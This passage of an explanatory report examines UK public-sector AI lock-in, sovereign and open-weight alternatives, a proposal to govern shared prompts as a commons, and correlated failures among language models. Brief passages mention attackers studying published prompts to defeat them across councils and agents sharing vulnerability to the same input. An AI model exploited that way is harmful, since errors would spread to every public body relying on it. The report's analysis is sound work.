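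These figures show how common the dependence is, but not how serious. A council that only stores old planning files with Amazon counts the same as one that pays benefits through Amazon's servers. The spending figures also cover far more than AI.

Leaving a cloud provider is hard. The competition regulator studied the cloud market for three years and found that customers rarely switch. It then accepted voluntary commitments from the companies on the fees they charge for moving data out. In March 2026, HMRC awarded Amazon Web Services, the only bidder, a ten-year contract worth £472 million, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

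### Two parliamentary reports

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported on this dependence twice in 2026. Its June report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), named supplier lock-in as one of four barriers to digital government and called ministers "worryingly comfortable" with it. A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would be too expensive or technically difficult, even if it wanted to. A July briefing from the House of Lords Library lists long contracts, proprietary technology and unusual data formats among the causes.

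The committee was most worried about Palantir, an American company that supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which brings together data from separate health service systems. UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) sets out the main demand, that the government use a break clause in 2027 to end the contract early, then build a replacement itself or find a British supplier. The MPs also wanted a costed exit plan by the end of 2026 and a legal duty on public bodies to prefer open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and reuse. They object to Palantir's work for US immigration services and to its political statements as well, and would presumably still object if there were no lock-in.

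The government replied in October. It agreed to write a strategy against lock-in, based on stronger in-house teams and more use of open standards, but neither promised nor refused to use the break clause, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, had told Computer Weekly in June that he would be surprised if more than a handful of the recommendations became policy soon.

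The committee's second report, *Science diplomacy*, came out in July, just after the American restrictions. Ministers had defined AI sovereignty as having enough leverage to keep Britain's access to AI, even if it does not own every layer. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports the committee's argument that the restrictions exposed the weakness of this approach. Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026) records that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, told the Commons that the restrictions proved "there is actually a kill switch". The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports a similar warning to MPs that week.

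A committee of MPs asked the government to define technology sovereignty and say which trade-offs it accepts. Ministers have declined to list the capabilities they want Britain to have, citing national security. The committee replied that this probably hides nothing from Russia or China but leaves British companies "in the dark", according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*.

On 10 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that he saw the problem less as dependence on any one country than as reliance on "narrow supply chains or single points of failure". His main remedy was diversification, which helps against an American export ban only if some of the suppliers are outside American control. According to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), Onwurah had asked in the March debate whether the government was aiming for "intelligent dependence", a consultancy's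 phrase, and said that Britain could aim higher.

Relying on British companies, as both reports largely do, would give the state less control than owning the component itself. A private British supplier can raise its prices, go bankrupt or accept an American takeover. Onwurah herself told the Commons how much she regretted that DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, had become part of Google instead of staying British-owned.

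### Degrees of control

Governments are spending billions on sovereignty, but it is still unclear how much control they can achieve, according to the think tank IPPR's *Locked in*. A public body can choose from several levels of control over an AI assistant.

The lowest level of public control is a foreign company's service in a British data centre. The data is held in Britain, but the company's home government still has power over the company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the British government had made no central assessment of what the Act means for its own data, though he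 pointed to the safeguards in data protection law. The supplier could also still withdraw the model.

A public body gains more control by using a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the UK's trade department does this on servers it rents from Amazon. The models run in a private network cut off from the public internet, and staff use them for work such as analysing trade agreements and consultation responses. A first trial with 15 users had no critical problems. Lambert calls cost one of the biggest challenges because graphics processors are expensive, and the department shares them between teams to spread the cost. Amazon could still switch off the servers, but the department could run the same model on another company's machines. It would need the supplier's agreement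 to do that with Claude or ChatGPT.

A public body that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't depend on a cloud company either. But it then has to buy the hardware, secure it, and have enough for the busiest day of the year.

### A chatbot on local machines in Portugal

Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has had a chatbot from a large technology company since January 2025. It guides people through more than 2,300 public services. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative built to run locally. University of Lisbon researchers built it in partnership with the state agency responsible for the portal and its commercial chatbot.

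The rival works much like GOV.UK Chat, with a knowledge base of about 2,300 pages copied from the portal. The model answers from up to three relevant documents and rejects questions it classifies as unrelated to public services. The best version uses Gervásio 70B, which has 70 billion weights. The Lisbon group adapted it for Portuguese from Llama, an open-weight model made by the American company Meta, and compressed it to fit into about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

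To test the system, the researchers chose 125 passages from the portal as correct answers and wrote a question for each. They added 21 questions that the portal could not answer, such as how to claim a refund for a tarot reading. They then produced a wordier version of every question, bringing the total to 292. Llama 3.3 70B scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how closely its meaning matched the expected answer.

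| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with the knowledge base | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Commercial gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Gervásio 8B with the knowledge base | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The best local system and the commercial one scored about the same. The researchers give no margin of error, so the gaps could be due to chance. A bigger weakness is that Gervásio 70B is an adapted version of the model that did the scoring, which may give higher scores to phrasing like its own. The scores also measure similarity, and a reply with one wrong deadline can be very similar to the right answer. The local system refused 6% of the questions it should have answered because it wrongly classified them as off-topic.

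Branco and colleagues call the costs "comfortably within reach" of government agencies, but they give no prices for hardware, electricity or staff, so they support "affordable" less well than "viable". They report that on a machine with ten Nvidia graphics cards, 100 people using the 70B model at once got 100 tokens (about 75 words) within 30 seconds in 95% of cases. With 500 people, the figure was 89 seconds. The small 8B model needed only 15 seconds for 500 people, but its answers were much worse. To give good answers on the day of a tax deadline, a national service would need many more cards.

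The results apply most directly to chatbots that answer from a knowledge base, though GOV.UK Chat searches about 40 times as many pages as the Lisbon system. They provide little evidence about plugins that look up or change personal records, because the Lisbon system did neither.

### Training a public model

Portugal can keep using Gervásio indefinitely, but it depends on Meta, or another developer of open models, for a newer model to adapt. A state that wants to avoid this dependence has to train its own model. Switzerland did so with Apertus, which two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They published the weights and documented the training data and methods, so other public bodies can run the model and check how they built it.

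Matching the best commercial models would cost far more. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that most states will never be able to match them, because the work takes billions of dollars and the US and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The British government puts its own investment in sovereign AI at £1.6 billion, according to the House of Lords Library, while OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $242.6 billion between them by April 2026. Even a publicly trained model would need imported chips and software from programmers around the world. Amanda Brock, who heads the open technology body OpenUK, says it is impossible to build valuable technology today without such international work.

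Prompt templates and knowledge bases are much cheaper to own. British officials already write the instructions for GOV.UK Chat and the guidance it searches. But changing models still means retesting the prompts, and a new search model usually means rebuilding the index. A public body can also own a plugin's code and run the server, but it still needs the cooperation of whichever company controls the records system the plugin connects to.

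### When the state owns the only component

A single state-owned component still concentrates risk. The Civil Service World opinion piece *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* warns that relying on a few suppliers could create a single point of failure for attackers to target. An in-house replacement for the NHS platform would also give attackers a single target. Public ownership does not stop a mistake in a shared prompt or knowledge base from reaching every council either.

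Governments also neglect systems they own. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found outdated and insecure systems across the public sector, and listed the NHS's National Programme for IT and the identity service GOV.UK Verify among earlier projects with poor results. Since then the government has abolished the department running its digital reforms, and Onwurah says this has added to doubts about who is responsible. An assistant would need new models, security fixes and regular testing for as long as it was in use, and money for such work is easy to cut because the damage takes time to show.

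An owner can also misuse its control. The state-owned Post Office prosecuted branch managers for shortfalls caused by errors in its accounting system, Horizon, and insisted for years that the system was reliable. Public ownership of the Post Office did not protect the people Horizon harmed. The scandal is not a fair test of software that the state builds and runs itself, though, because a private company, Fujitsu, supplied Horizon. Ministers who controlled a shared AI assistant could quietly change the prompt template that every council uses so that the assistant discourages appeals or praises a disputed policy.

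Supporters of public ownership reply that the state can at least correct a system it controls. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, argues that a government with open-source software can change the code itself or hire a different company to maintain it. Ownership also makes protection against outages cheaper, since the state can run copies of one model in several data centres without paying for another licence. Publishing the prompt template and every change to it would make political interference easier to spot, although someone independent of ministers would still have to check what was published.

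A public model can be useful without being the best in the world. The Lisbon researchers argue that small models are good enough for well-defined administrative tasks, and their results offer some support for this in answering questions about public services. A government could rent a stronger commercial model for difficult work and keep its own simpler model as a backup for essential services, as long as it keeps the backup up to date and has enough machines to handle the extra load.

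## The case for running shared prompts and tools as a commons

A city can own its AI model, run it on its own machines and still let one official or contractor write the model's instructions. Rashid Mushkani, a researcher at the Université de Montréal, argues in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) that residents and public bodies should write and review those instructions together. A commons is a resource governed by its users, under rules they can change. Mushkani's proposed version, Prompt Commons, is a collection of prompt templates, each with a version number, a record of who wrote it and why, a licence, and a procedure for complaints and appeals.

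### Policy choices inside a prompt

A planner might ask an assistant for a memo on a scheme to replace parking spaces with a cycle lane. The prompt template could instruct the model to start with the effects on traffic and shops, or with the effects on people who cannot drive. The two resulting memos would probably stress different things, even with the same model and scheme. A councillor who reads only one won't know that someone chose the emphasis beforehand.

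Mushkani regards such choices as policy, though public bodies rarely do. GSA made such a choice when it told its chat tool to steer users away from "polarizing" topics. Prompt templates pass between teams, contractors and suppliers without any policy review, and once one becomes the default, staff can mistake its assumptions for facts about the model or the question. Responsibility is also hard to trace, because the developer controls the model, a supplier often controls the prompt, and the public body receives answers with no record of what shaped them.

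This reasoning applies much less to a prompt that tidies up meeting notes, and most entries in the British prompt libraries are for similar office work. Developers might also make prompt governance unnecessary by training models to give balanced answers however the prompt frames the task. Mushkani proposes testing this by giving one model the same cases with prompts from differently run collections and checking whether the answers or the rate of harm change. If neither changes, governing the prompts adds little.

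### From proposal to appeal

A Prompt Commons can operate in one of three states, each with stricter rules than the one before:

- **Open:** any registered contributor can propose prompts. Maintainers, the people who review changes and issue releases, remove only spam and unsafe content.
- **Curated:** a maintainer must approve each prompt against a published checklist, and each release must include prompts from a minimum range of groups and places.
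- **Veto-enabled:** the curated rules apply, and designated organisations can also block a prompt they consider harmful until reviewers have dealt with the complaint.

Imagine that a disability group in a city with a veto-enabled commons proposes this prompt: "When you compare street designs, check first whether a wheelchair user can travel the whole route without help." The group records its name, its neighbourhood, the value it wants to promote (accessibility) and its consent to publication. The checklist in an earlier version of the proposal, *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025), allows at most 60 words and no personal data. It also requires a counter-prompt that promotes an opposing value, here perhaps one that puts trees and seating first. A maintainer approves the prompt and records the reasons, and the prompt is released in version 3.2 of the collection. The planning department adopts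 that version and logs its number with every answer.

Some months later, an organisation for older people notices that the assistant keeps recommending the removal of benches to widen pavements. It files a veto, and the prompt goes into quarantine, so no new release can include it. In the meantime, the department can return to an earlier version. Reviewers have a fixed period to settle the complaint and log the result. In this case, they add a line about places to rest and issue version 3.3. If the disability group objects to the new wording, it can appeal, and the 2025 proposal sets a 72-hour target for appeals. The department can use its log to find the street designs it assessed with version 3.2 and reassess them.

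Compared with the existing British prompt libraries, a commons would add the veto, the appeal and the link from each answer to an exact version. It would also give residents' groups a say, whereas the libraries take their prompts mainly from staff.

### The Montréal pilot

Mushkani tested parts of this with organisations for disabled people, immigrants, older people, women and LGBTQ+ residents, among others. Participants wrote 443 short prompts about streets and public spaces. Software then paraphrased them and expanded them into further scenarios, bringing the total to 3,317.

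Mushkani gave one language model 50 short descriptions of street-planning dilemmas and kept its settings the same so that only the prompts differed. For each dilemma, the model had to prioritize cars and parking, prioritize walking, cycling, transit and accessibility, or choose a mixed answer. Twelve raters, two from each of six groups, scored the answers from 1 to 7 for how acceptable they were to their own group, without knowing which method had produced which answer.

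| Source of the prompt | Mixed or compromise answers | Mean acceptability (out of 7) | Mean repair time (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single author | 24% | 4.35 | Not reported |
| Open commons | 48–52% | Not reported | 30.5 hours |
| Curated commons | 48–52% | 4.92 | 11.8 hours |
| Veto-enabled commons | 48–52% | 5.48 | 5.6 hours |

In another method, the model received six prompts from different groups and an instruction to point out conflicts and propose a compromise. It gave a mixed answer 51% of the time.

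The number of mixed answers rose from 12 out of 50 to at least 24, which is more than chance would usually produce, so the prompts evidently changed the model's advice. It is much less clear that governance did. Mushkani (2025) describes the single-author prompt as "a strong, opinionated prompt by one individual", and such a prompt would produce fewer compromises than a milder one, whoever wrote it. The share of mixed answers was also about as high in the open commons, where nobody selects the prompts, as in the other two. A fairer comparison would use ordinary prompts by several planning officers.

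It is also somewhat unclear which options the model chose between. The 2025 version describes the three options as left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, while the 2026 version describes them in terms of cars, access and compromise. Both versions report the same percentages, but a model might answer a question about left and right differently from one about parking.

The acceptability scores favour the commons, but each group's score comes from only two people. The groups' averages were closer together with curated prompts than with the single author's, but somewhat further apart again when vetoes were enabled. There is no score for the open commons, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from curation and how much from replacing an opinionated prompt.

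Mushkani drew the simulation's repair times at random from distributions with preset averages of 36, 12 and 6 hours, as an appendix to the 2025 version explains. The results are therefore not evidence of faster repairs. In a real city, a veto might just as well slow repairs, since reviewers have to find time to meet and agree.

In the 2026 paper, Mushkani presents the pilot as an illustration and claims no general effect from it. Mushkani also lists results that would count against the proposal: negligible changes in the answers, no improvement in tracing them to a prompt, or more harm or slower repairs than a comparable system with similar resources. A test on benefits advice would be especially useful because someone who asks whether they qualify for a benefit needs the correct answer, whereas a compromise can be a sensible answer to a dispute over parking.

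### Ostrom's principles and how well they fit

Prompt Commons takes its rules from the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics. Ostrom found that many pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems had a defined group of users who made and enforced their own rules, and that some of these systems had lasted for centuries. Many people had believed that only private owners or the state could protect such resources, because the ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders will ruin a shared pasture when each gains the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the cost. Ostrom found that Hardin had described a pasture open to everyone.

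The detailed rules varied so much from place to place that Ostrom could not link particular ones to success. She identified eight broader principles instead, and Mushkani translates each into a rule for prompts.

| Ostrom's principle | Rule in Prompt Commons |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The commons defines which places and groups it covers, and contributors declare their affiliation |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Every prompt names a place, and maintainers favour prompts grounded in local policy |
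| Users can change the rules | Changes to quotas and checklists need public proposals and votes |
| Monitoring | A public log links every accepted prompt to the discussion about it |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties range from small corrections to temporary suspension |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Appeals have a 72-hour target |
| Recognition by outside authorities | The city recognises the commons as an advisory asset |
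| Nested layers | Neighbourhood collections feed a citywide one |

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 studies and found the principles well supported. But those studies cover resources such as forests and fisheries, whereas any number of people can use a prompt without leaving less for others. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder (2020) write in *Digital commons* that shared digital resources do not suffer from overuse, but can suffer from too few contributors and from errors or vandalism. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the work of curating, documenting and hosting a digital resource is scarce even though the resource itself is not.

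Mushkani's version of Ostrom's second principle omits the requirement that what people take from the commons bear some relation to the labour, money or materials they put in. In Prompt Commons, a city that copies a thousand prompts owes their authors only credit, so the maintainers could end up serving hundreds of cities with the time and money of one. Many open-source projects already depend on unpaid maintenance. Sanctions are also weaker than in a fishing village, because a suspended contributor can keep using a copy.

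Ostrom's seventh principle, that authorities do not challenge users' right to make their own rules, is also somewhat weaker here, because a city can ignore a veto from an advisory commons. The city has good reason to keep that power, since the council is legally responsible for its decisions and cannot hand them to a group of local organisations. However, residents may stop contributing if the city often overrules them.

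### Digital public goods and responsibility after release

A related idea is the digital public good, which is open software, data or content, or an open AI system, that meets a nine-part standard on matters such as licensing, privacy and avoiding harm. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, reports 241 approved goods at the beginning of 2026. No AI system had yet fully met the standard, partly because developers often cannot publish all their training data. A collection of prompts has no training data to publish and might qualify as open content, for which the standard requires a Creative Commons licence. Mushkani already recommends a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the prompts if they credit the source.

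Mushkani suggests that plugins and other tools built on the prompts carry licences that forbid listed harmful uses, such as harassment. Software under such a licence does not meet the standard. The experts who advised on the standard also thought these licences were too hard to enforce to prevent harm.

Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed 20 experts and surveyed 37 people. Respondents who considered open source essential tended to put less weight on public benefit. The sample is small, but the distinction between openness and public benefit is useful for prompts, because a prompt that a city publishes under an open-source licence can still give bad advice. Stinckwich and colleagues conclude that someone has to keep testing a system and handling complaints for as long as people use it. They want each digital public good that uses AI to have a published "responsibility map" that divides these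 duties among developers, maintainers, auditors and the bodies that buy or deploy it.

Prompt Commons would benefit from such a map. Mushkani makes developers responsible for the model's general behaviour, and public institutions and their communities responsible for how prompts frame local questions. This division works in the city where the community wrote the prompt. But if a council elsewhere copies the prompt and a resident there complains, the original maintainers may not know that the council exists. Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder note that open licences also do not settle who is liable if a work infringes someone's copyright, which could deter institutions from using it.

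### Capture, caution and secrecy

Critics worry that well-funded groups will take over a commons. An organisation with paid staff has more time to propose prompts, attend reviews and file vetoes than a few volunteers do. Mushkani's safeguards are the veto, minimum coverage for each group and public records of the discussions. The 2025 version adds rotating seats for maintainers. These would help, but someone still has to decide which organisations get a veto. A residents' association that dislikes new housing could use its veto to block every prompt that favours building more.

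The pilot also had gaps in who took part. The word "Indigenous" appeared in none of the 443 prompts that participants wrote but in 1.4% of the larger set, so the mentions came from the augmentation. Counting them toward a quota would have made a group's concerns look represented when no participant had raised them. Stinckwich and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a process looks inclusive but the people it affects have no real power. To guard against this, a commons would have to count only prompts that people wrote.

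A second worry is that vetoes and compromises will make assistants too cautious to be useful. Compromise can favour the status quo and let officials avoid responsibility for a choice. In the pilot, a recommendation to defer the decision counted as a mixed answer, so some of the apparent balance may have been delay. Mushkani replies that the right amount of compromise depends on the task, and that a drift towards mixed answers in every task would show that the rules were wrong. The 2025 version also includes a clearly labelled "decisiveness mode" for urgent work. This reply is reasonable, but someone has to decide in advance which tasks call for a firm answer.

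Publishing prompts can also help attackers, who can study the exact wording for ways around it. Sharing increases the danger, because a trick that defeats a prompt in one council will probably work in every council that uses the same prompt and model. Mushkani would allow a commons to publish the authorship record and change log while showing the text only to authorised reviewers. If openness measurably increased successful attacks, the commons should restrict it further. But restrictions prevent councils without access from copying a prompt and outsiders from finding mistakes in it. Restricted access makes most sense for prompts that control plugins with access to personal records, and little sense for a prompt about street design.

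### When everyone adopts the same commons

A successful commons becomes a shared component itself. If 300 cities adopted one curated collection, a bad prompt that passed review could reach all of them, as could a change made by an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account. Mushkani is mainly concerned with whose values a prompt contains, and the pilot did not test what happens when many cities depend on the same collection.

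If cities used prompts directly from the live collection, a mistaken or malicious veto could take a useful prompt away from all of them. The 2025 version also includes "prompt strikes", in which authors temporarily withdraw their prompts to protest misuse, so that the assistant performs noticeably worse. A city with its own copy could carry on through a strike, but a quarantine would not affect its copy either. Cities could deal with this by keeping copies of numbered releases and signing up for warnings about them.

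The nested layers offer some protection against shared errors. Cities could share a checklist and security tests while each kept its own collection of prompts, so that a poor judgement in one city did not spread to the rest. This works only if people in different places write their own prompts. The 3,317 prompts in the pilot are less diverse than they look, because the software made up to five paraphrases of each original. A false assumption in an original could survive in all of its paraphrases.

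If a supplier or government withdraws access to the model, a commons saves only the prompts. The pilot did not cover plugins or knowledge bases. Public bodies could maintain a plugin's code together, but someone would still have to run the server and guard its access to case records. Residents would have little to negotiate in a knowledge base of official rules, because a tax deadline is not a matter of competing values. They could still report a wrong date through the complaints procedure, and a quarantine would stop the assistant from repeating it while officials corrected the page.

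## Do bodies that share a component make the same mistakes?

A mistake in a shared component can affect every body that uses it, whoever owns the component or writes its rules. Separate components are safer only if they make different mistakes. In experiments with computer programs and language models, separate systems often fail on the same cases, though less often than copies of one system do. Whether this reduction in shared mistakes is worth paying for depends on how harm grows when many bodies fail at once.

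### A hundred bodies and a 2% risk

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 100 public bodies has a 2% chance of a serious fault this year. On average, two will have a fault, whether or not they share a component. If their systems are independent, the number will usually be between zero and five, and there is an 87% chance that at least one body has a fault. If all 100 rely on one component and nothing else can go wrong, there is a 98% chance of no faults and a 2% chance that all 100 fail together.

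Statisticians measure this spread with the variance, the average squared distance from the expected number. For n bodies that each have a chance p of failing, the formula is:

variance = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The first part, np(1 − p), is the variance for independent bodies, here 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96. The symbol ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the faults of two bodies. It is 0 if a fault at one body makes a fault at another no more likely, and 1 if the two always fail together. The formula multiplies ρ by n − 1 because each body has 99 others it can fail with. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is roughly the typical distance from the average. It is 1.4 bodies when ρ is 0 and 14 when ρ is 1. With so many bodies, even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples it, from 1.4 to 4.6.

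If harm grows in proportion to the number of bodies that fail, this spread makes no difference. Suppose every affected council has to send out 1,000 corrected letters. A hundred failures then require 100 times as many letters as one, and sharing is the better choice if it lowers the fault rate at all.

But harm can grow faster than that, because councils whose systems have all failed cannot lend each other staff. A simple way to represent this is to assume that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures do 100 times as much harm as one. Average harm is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its average, which is about 6 units for independent systems (1.96 + 4) and 200 for one shared system. Sharing reduces average harm only if it makes faults about 34 times rarer, which means a 0.06% chance each year, or one fault in about 1,700 years.

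| Arrangement | Chance of any fault | Standard deviation | Average harm | Fault rate that would bring harm down to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent components | 87% | 1.4 | 6 | 2% |
| Five components for 20 bodies each | 10% | 6.3 | 43 | 0.3% |
| One component for all | 2% | 14 | 200 | 0.06% |

Five components would therefore need to be only about seven times as reliable as 100 separate ones, which a good central team might achieve.

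The assumption that cost rises with the square of the number of bodies affected is too pessimistic for some faults. A mistake in a live shared prompt needs only one investigation and one correction, so the same mistake at 100 councils may cost less than 100 times as much as at one. Copied prompts should have a lower ρ than live services because they diverge as teams edit them.

### Separate programs that fail together

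These calculations treat separate systems as independent. Engineers once made the same assumption about critical software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Airbus used two separate programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 aircraft. Swedish State Railways also used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

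In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. The students wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

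Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and some cases caused eight programs to fail. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, which suggests that people who never speak to each other can still make mistakes in the same places. Supporters of the method replied that a stricter development process would have prevented many of the joint failures.

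Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification, word for word, to 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked each to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the trial cases. In the million-case test, two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Failures overlapped even between programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents.

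Majority voting still helped a lot. A single program failed 387 cases on average, while a group of three failed 131. About two thirds of the groups of three never failed. But if failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed fewer than one case on average.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%, so the two extra programs added almost nothing. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. A second model is worth having, but a government that pays for one should expect less than half of the protection that independent failures would give. This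 estimate comes from programming problems, and the figure could be higher or lower for advice to the public.

Testing cannot tell a buyer whether its components fail independently, at least for serious faults. Two independent components with a 2% yearly risk would fail together only about once in 2,500 years, which is too rare to check by waiting. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued, about aerospace software at NASA, that no practical experiment can show that failures are independent when they have to be extremely rare. A buyer can measure how often two assistants give the same wrong answer to ordinary questions, and can look for layers they share, but both are indirect evidence about a rare disaster.

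### When different language models are wrong

Language models give wrong answers often enough for researchers to compare their errors directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
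|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more than others, and so did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so improving models may not make them more independent. But better models make fewer errors, so joint errors can become rarer even if they make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

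These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. They are not values of ρ, which depends on how often both are wrong. They are still useful to an office that has a second model check the first and sends disagreements to an official. The official would see the cases in which only one model is wrong, but if the agreement rate is 60%, would not see 60% of the cases in which both are wrong.

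Some of this agreement may have an innocent explanation. Two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hardest question in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.)

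However, a second experiment shows that this method can hide a real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed nearly independent because the method classed any question they all got wrong as hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies that could answer some of those questions. In the Hugging Face data, question difficulty did not explain all of the correlation, and the remainder was associated with shared origins, such as a common developer or model family.

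Two models may both give a benefit claimant with complicated papers the wrong answer, either because the case is hard or because their developers trained them alike. The cause makes no difference to the claimant, but it affects the remedy. If the models share errors because of common origins, the office should choose its second model from an unrelated family. If they share errors because the cases are hard, another model will not help much, and the office should send such cases to an experienced official.

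Models also make similar errors in specialised subjects. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of what language models know about the world's writing systems, collected 12,000 answers from four models. It found that the models wrongly attributed the same features to scripts, with an average correlation of 0.91 between their patterns of error. That figure compares error rates for types of feature, so it cannot be used in the variance formula either. But it is a reason for caution in subjects where most models were probably trained on much the same books and websites.

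### What sharing adds

Bodies that use the same model should have a higher ρ than bodies that use different ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had groups of ten AI agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. When two agents ran on the same model, their errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. By the variance formula, ten such agents were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 divided by 1 + 9ρ). A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent alone (70.2%).

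With a correlation of 0.68, the standard deviation for the 100 public bodies would be 11.6, not far below the 14 for complete sharing. This figure is only an illustration, because the agents all answered the same questions, while a housing office and a hospital ask their assistants about different things. A wrong forecast is also much less serious than the faults in the example.

Some official guidance already treats this as a risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report supported by the Australian government, lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In this failure, agents built on similar models may all be vulnerable to the same input. The report's advice is for a single organisation that runs several agents, but the same reasoning applies to several organisations that each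 run one.

Systems can also share parts without being copies. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems with common parts will fail the same people more often. To test it, they calculated a score by dividing the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected by chance. If two systems each fail 10% of people, we would expect both to fail 1% of people by chance. If both in fact fail 3%, the score is 3.

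Bommasani and colleagues first tested the effect of shared training data. They trained simple models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or had health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same records with models that each learned from different records out of the same source. With some exceptions, sharing records led to more joint failure. The error rates of the individual models hardly changed, so an auditor who checked each model's accuracy separately would have missed the increase. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compared groups could miss it too.

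Results for foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. In tests on photographs of celebrities, systems built on one shared model had fewer joint failures than systems trained from scratch, contrary to the hypothesis. In both the image tests and a set of language tests, joint failures were more common when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it than when they retrained the whole model.

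Most public bodies use commercial models unchanged, which resembles the experimental setup that produced more joint failure. But the models tested, CLIP and RoBERTa, are much smaller and older than those in today's assistants, and the tasks were simple classifications. The experiments are therefore better evidence that shared components can cause joint failure than of how much joint failure they cause now.

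### One prompt or knowledge base for several models

A council that switches models but keeps its prompt template may keep some of its errors too. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, every model received the same written specification, and the researchers traced many of the joint failures to parts of it that were especially hard or ambiguous. A prompt template could cause the same problem. If it tells an assistant to compare a resident's "income" with a limit, without saying whether that means before or after tax, several models may make the same wrong guess.

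The experiment does not show how many of the failures came from the shared wording. Finding out would require giving the same models several independently written specifications and seeing whether joint failures became rarer. A specification for one program is also much narrower than a prompt applied to thousands of residents' questions.

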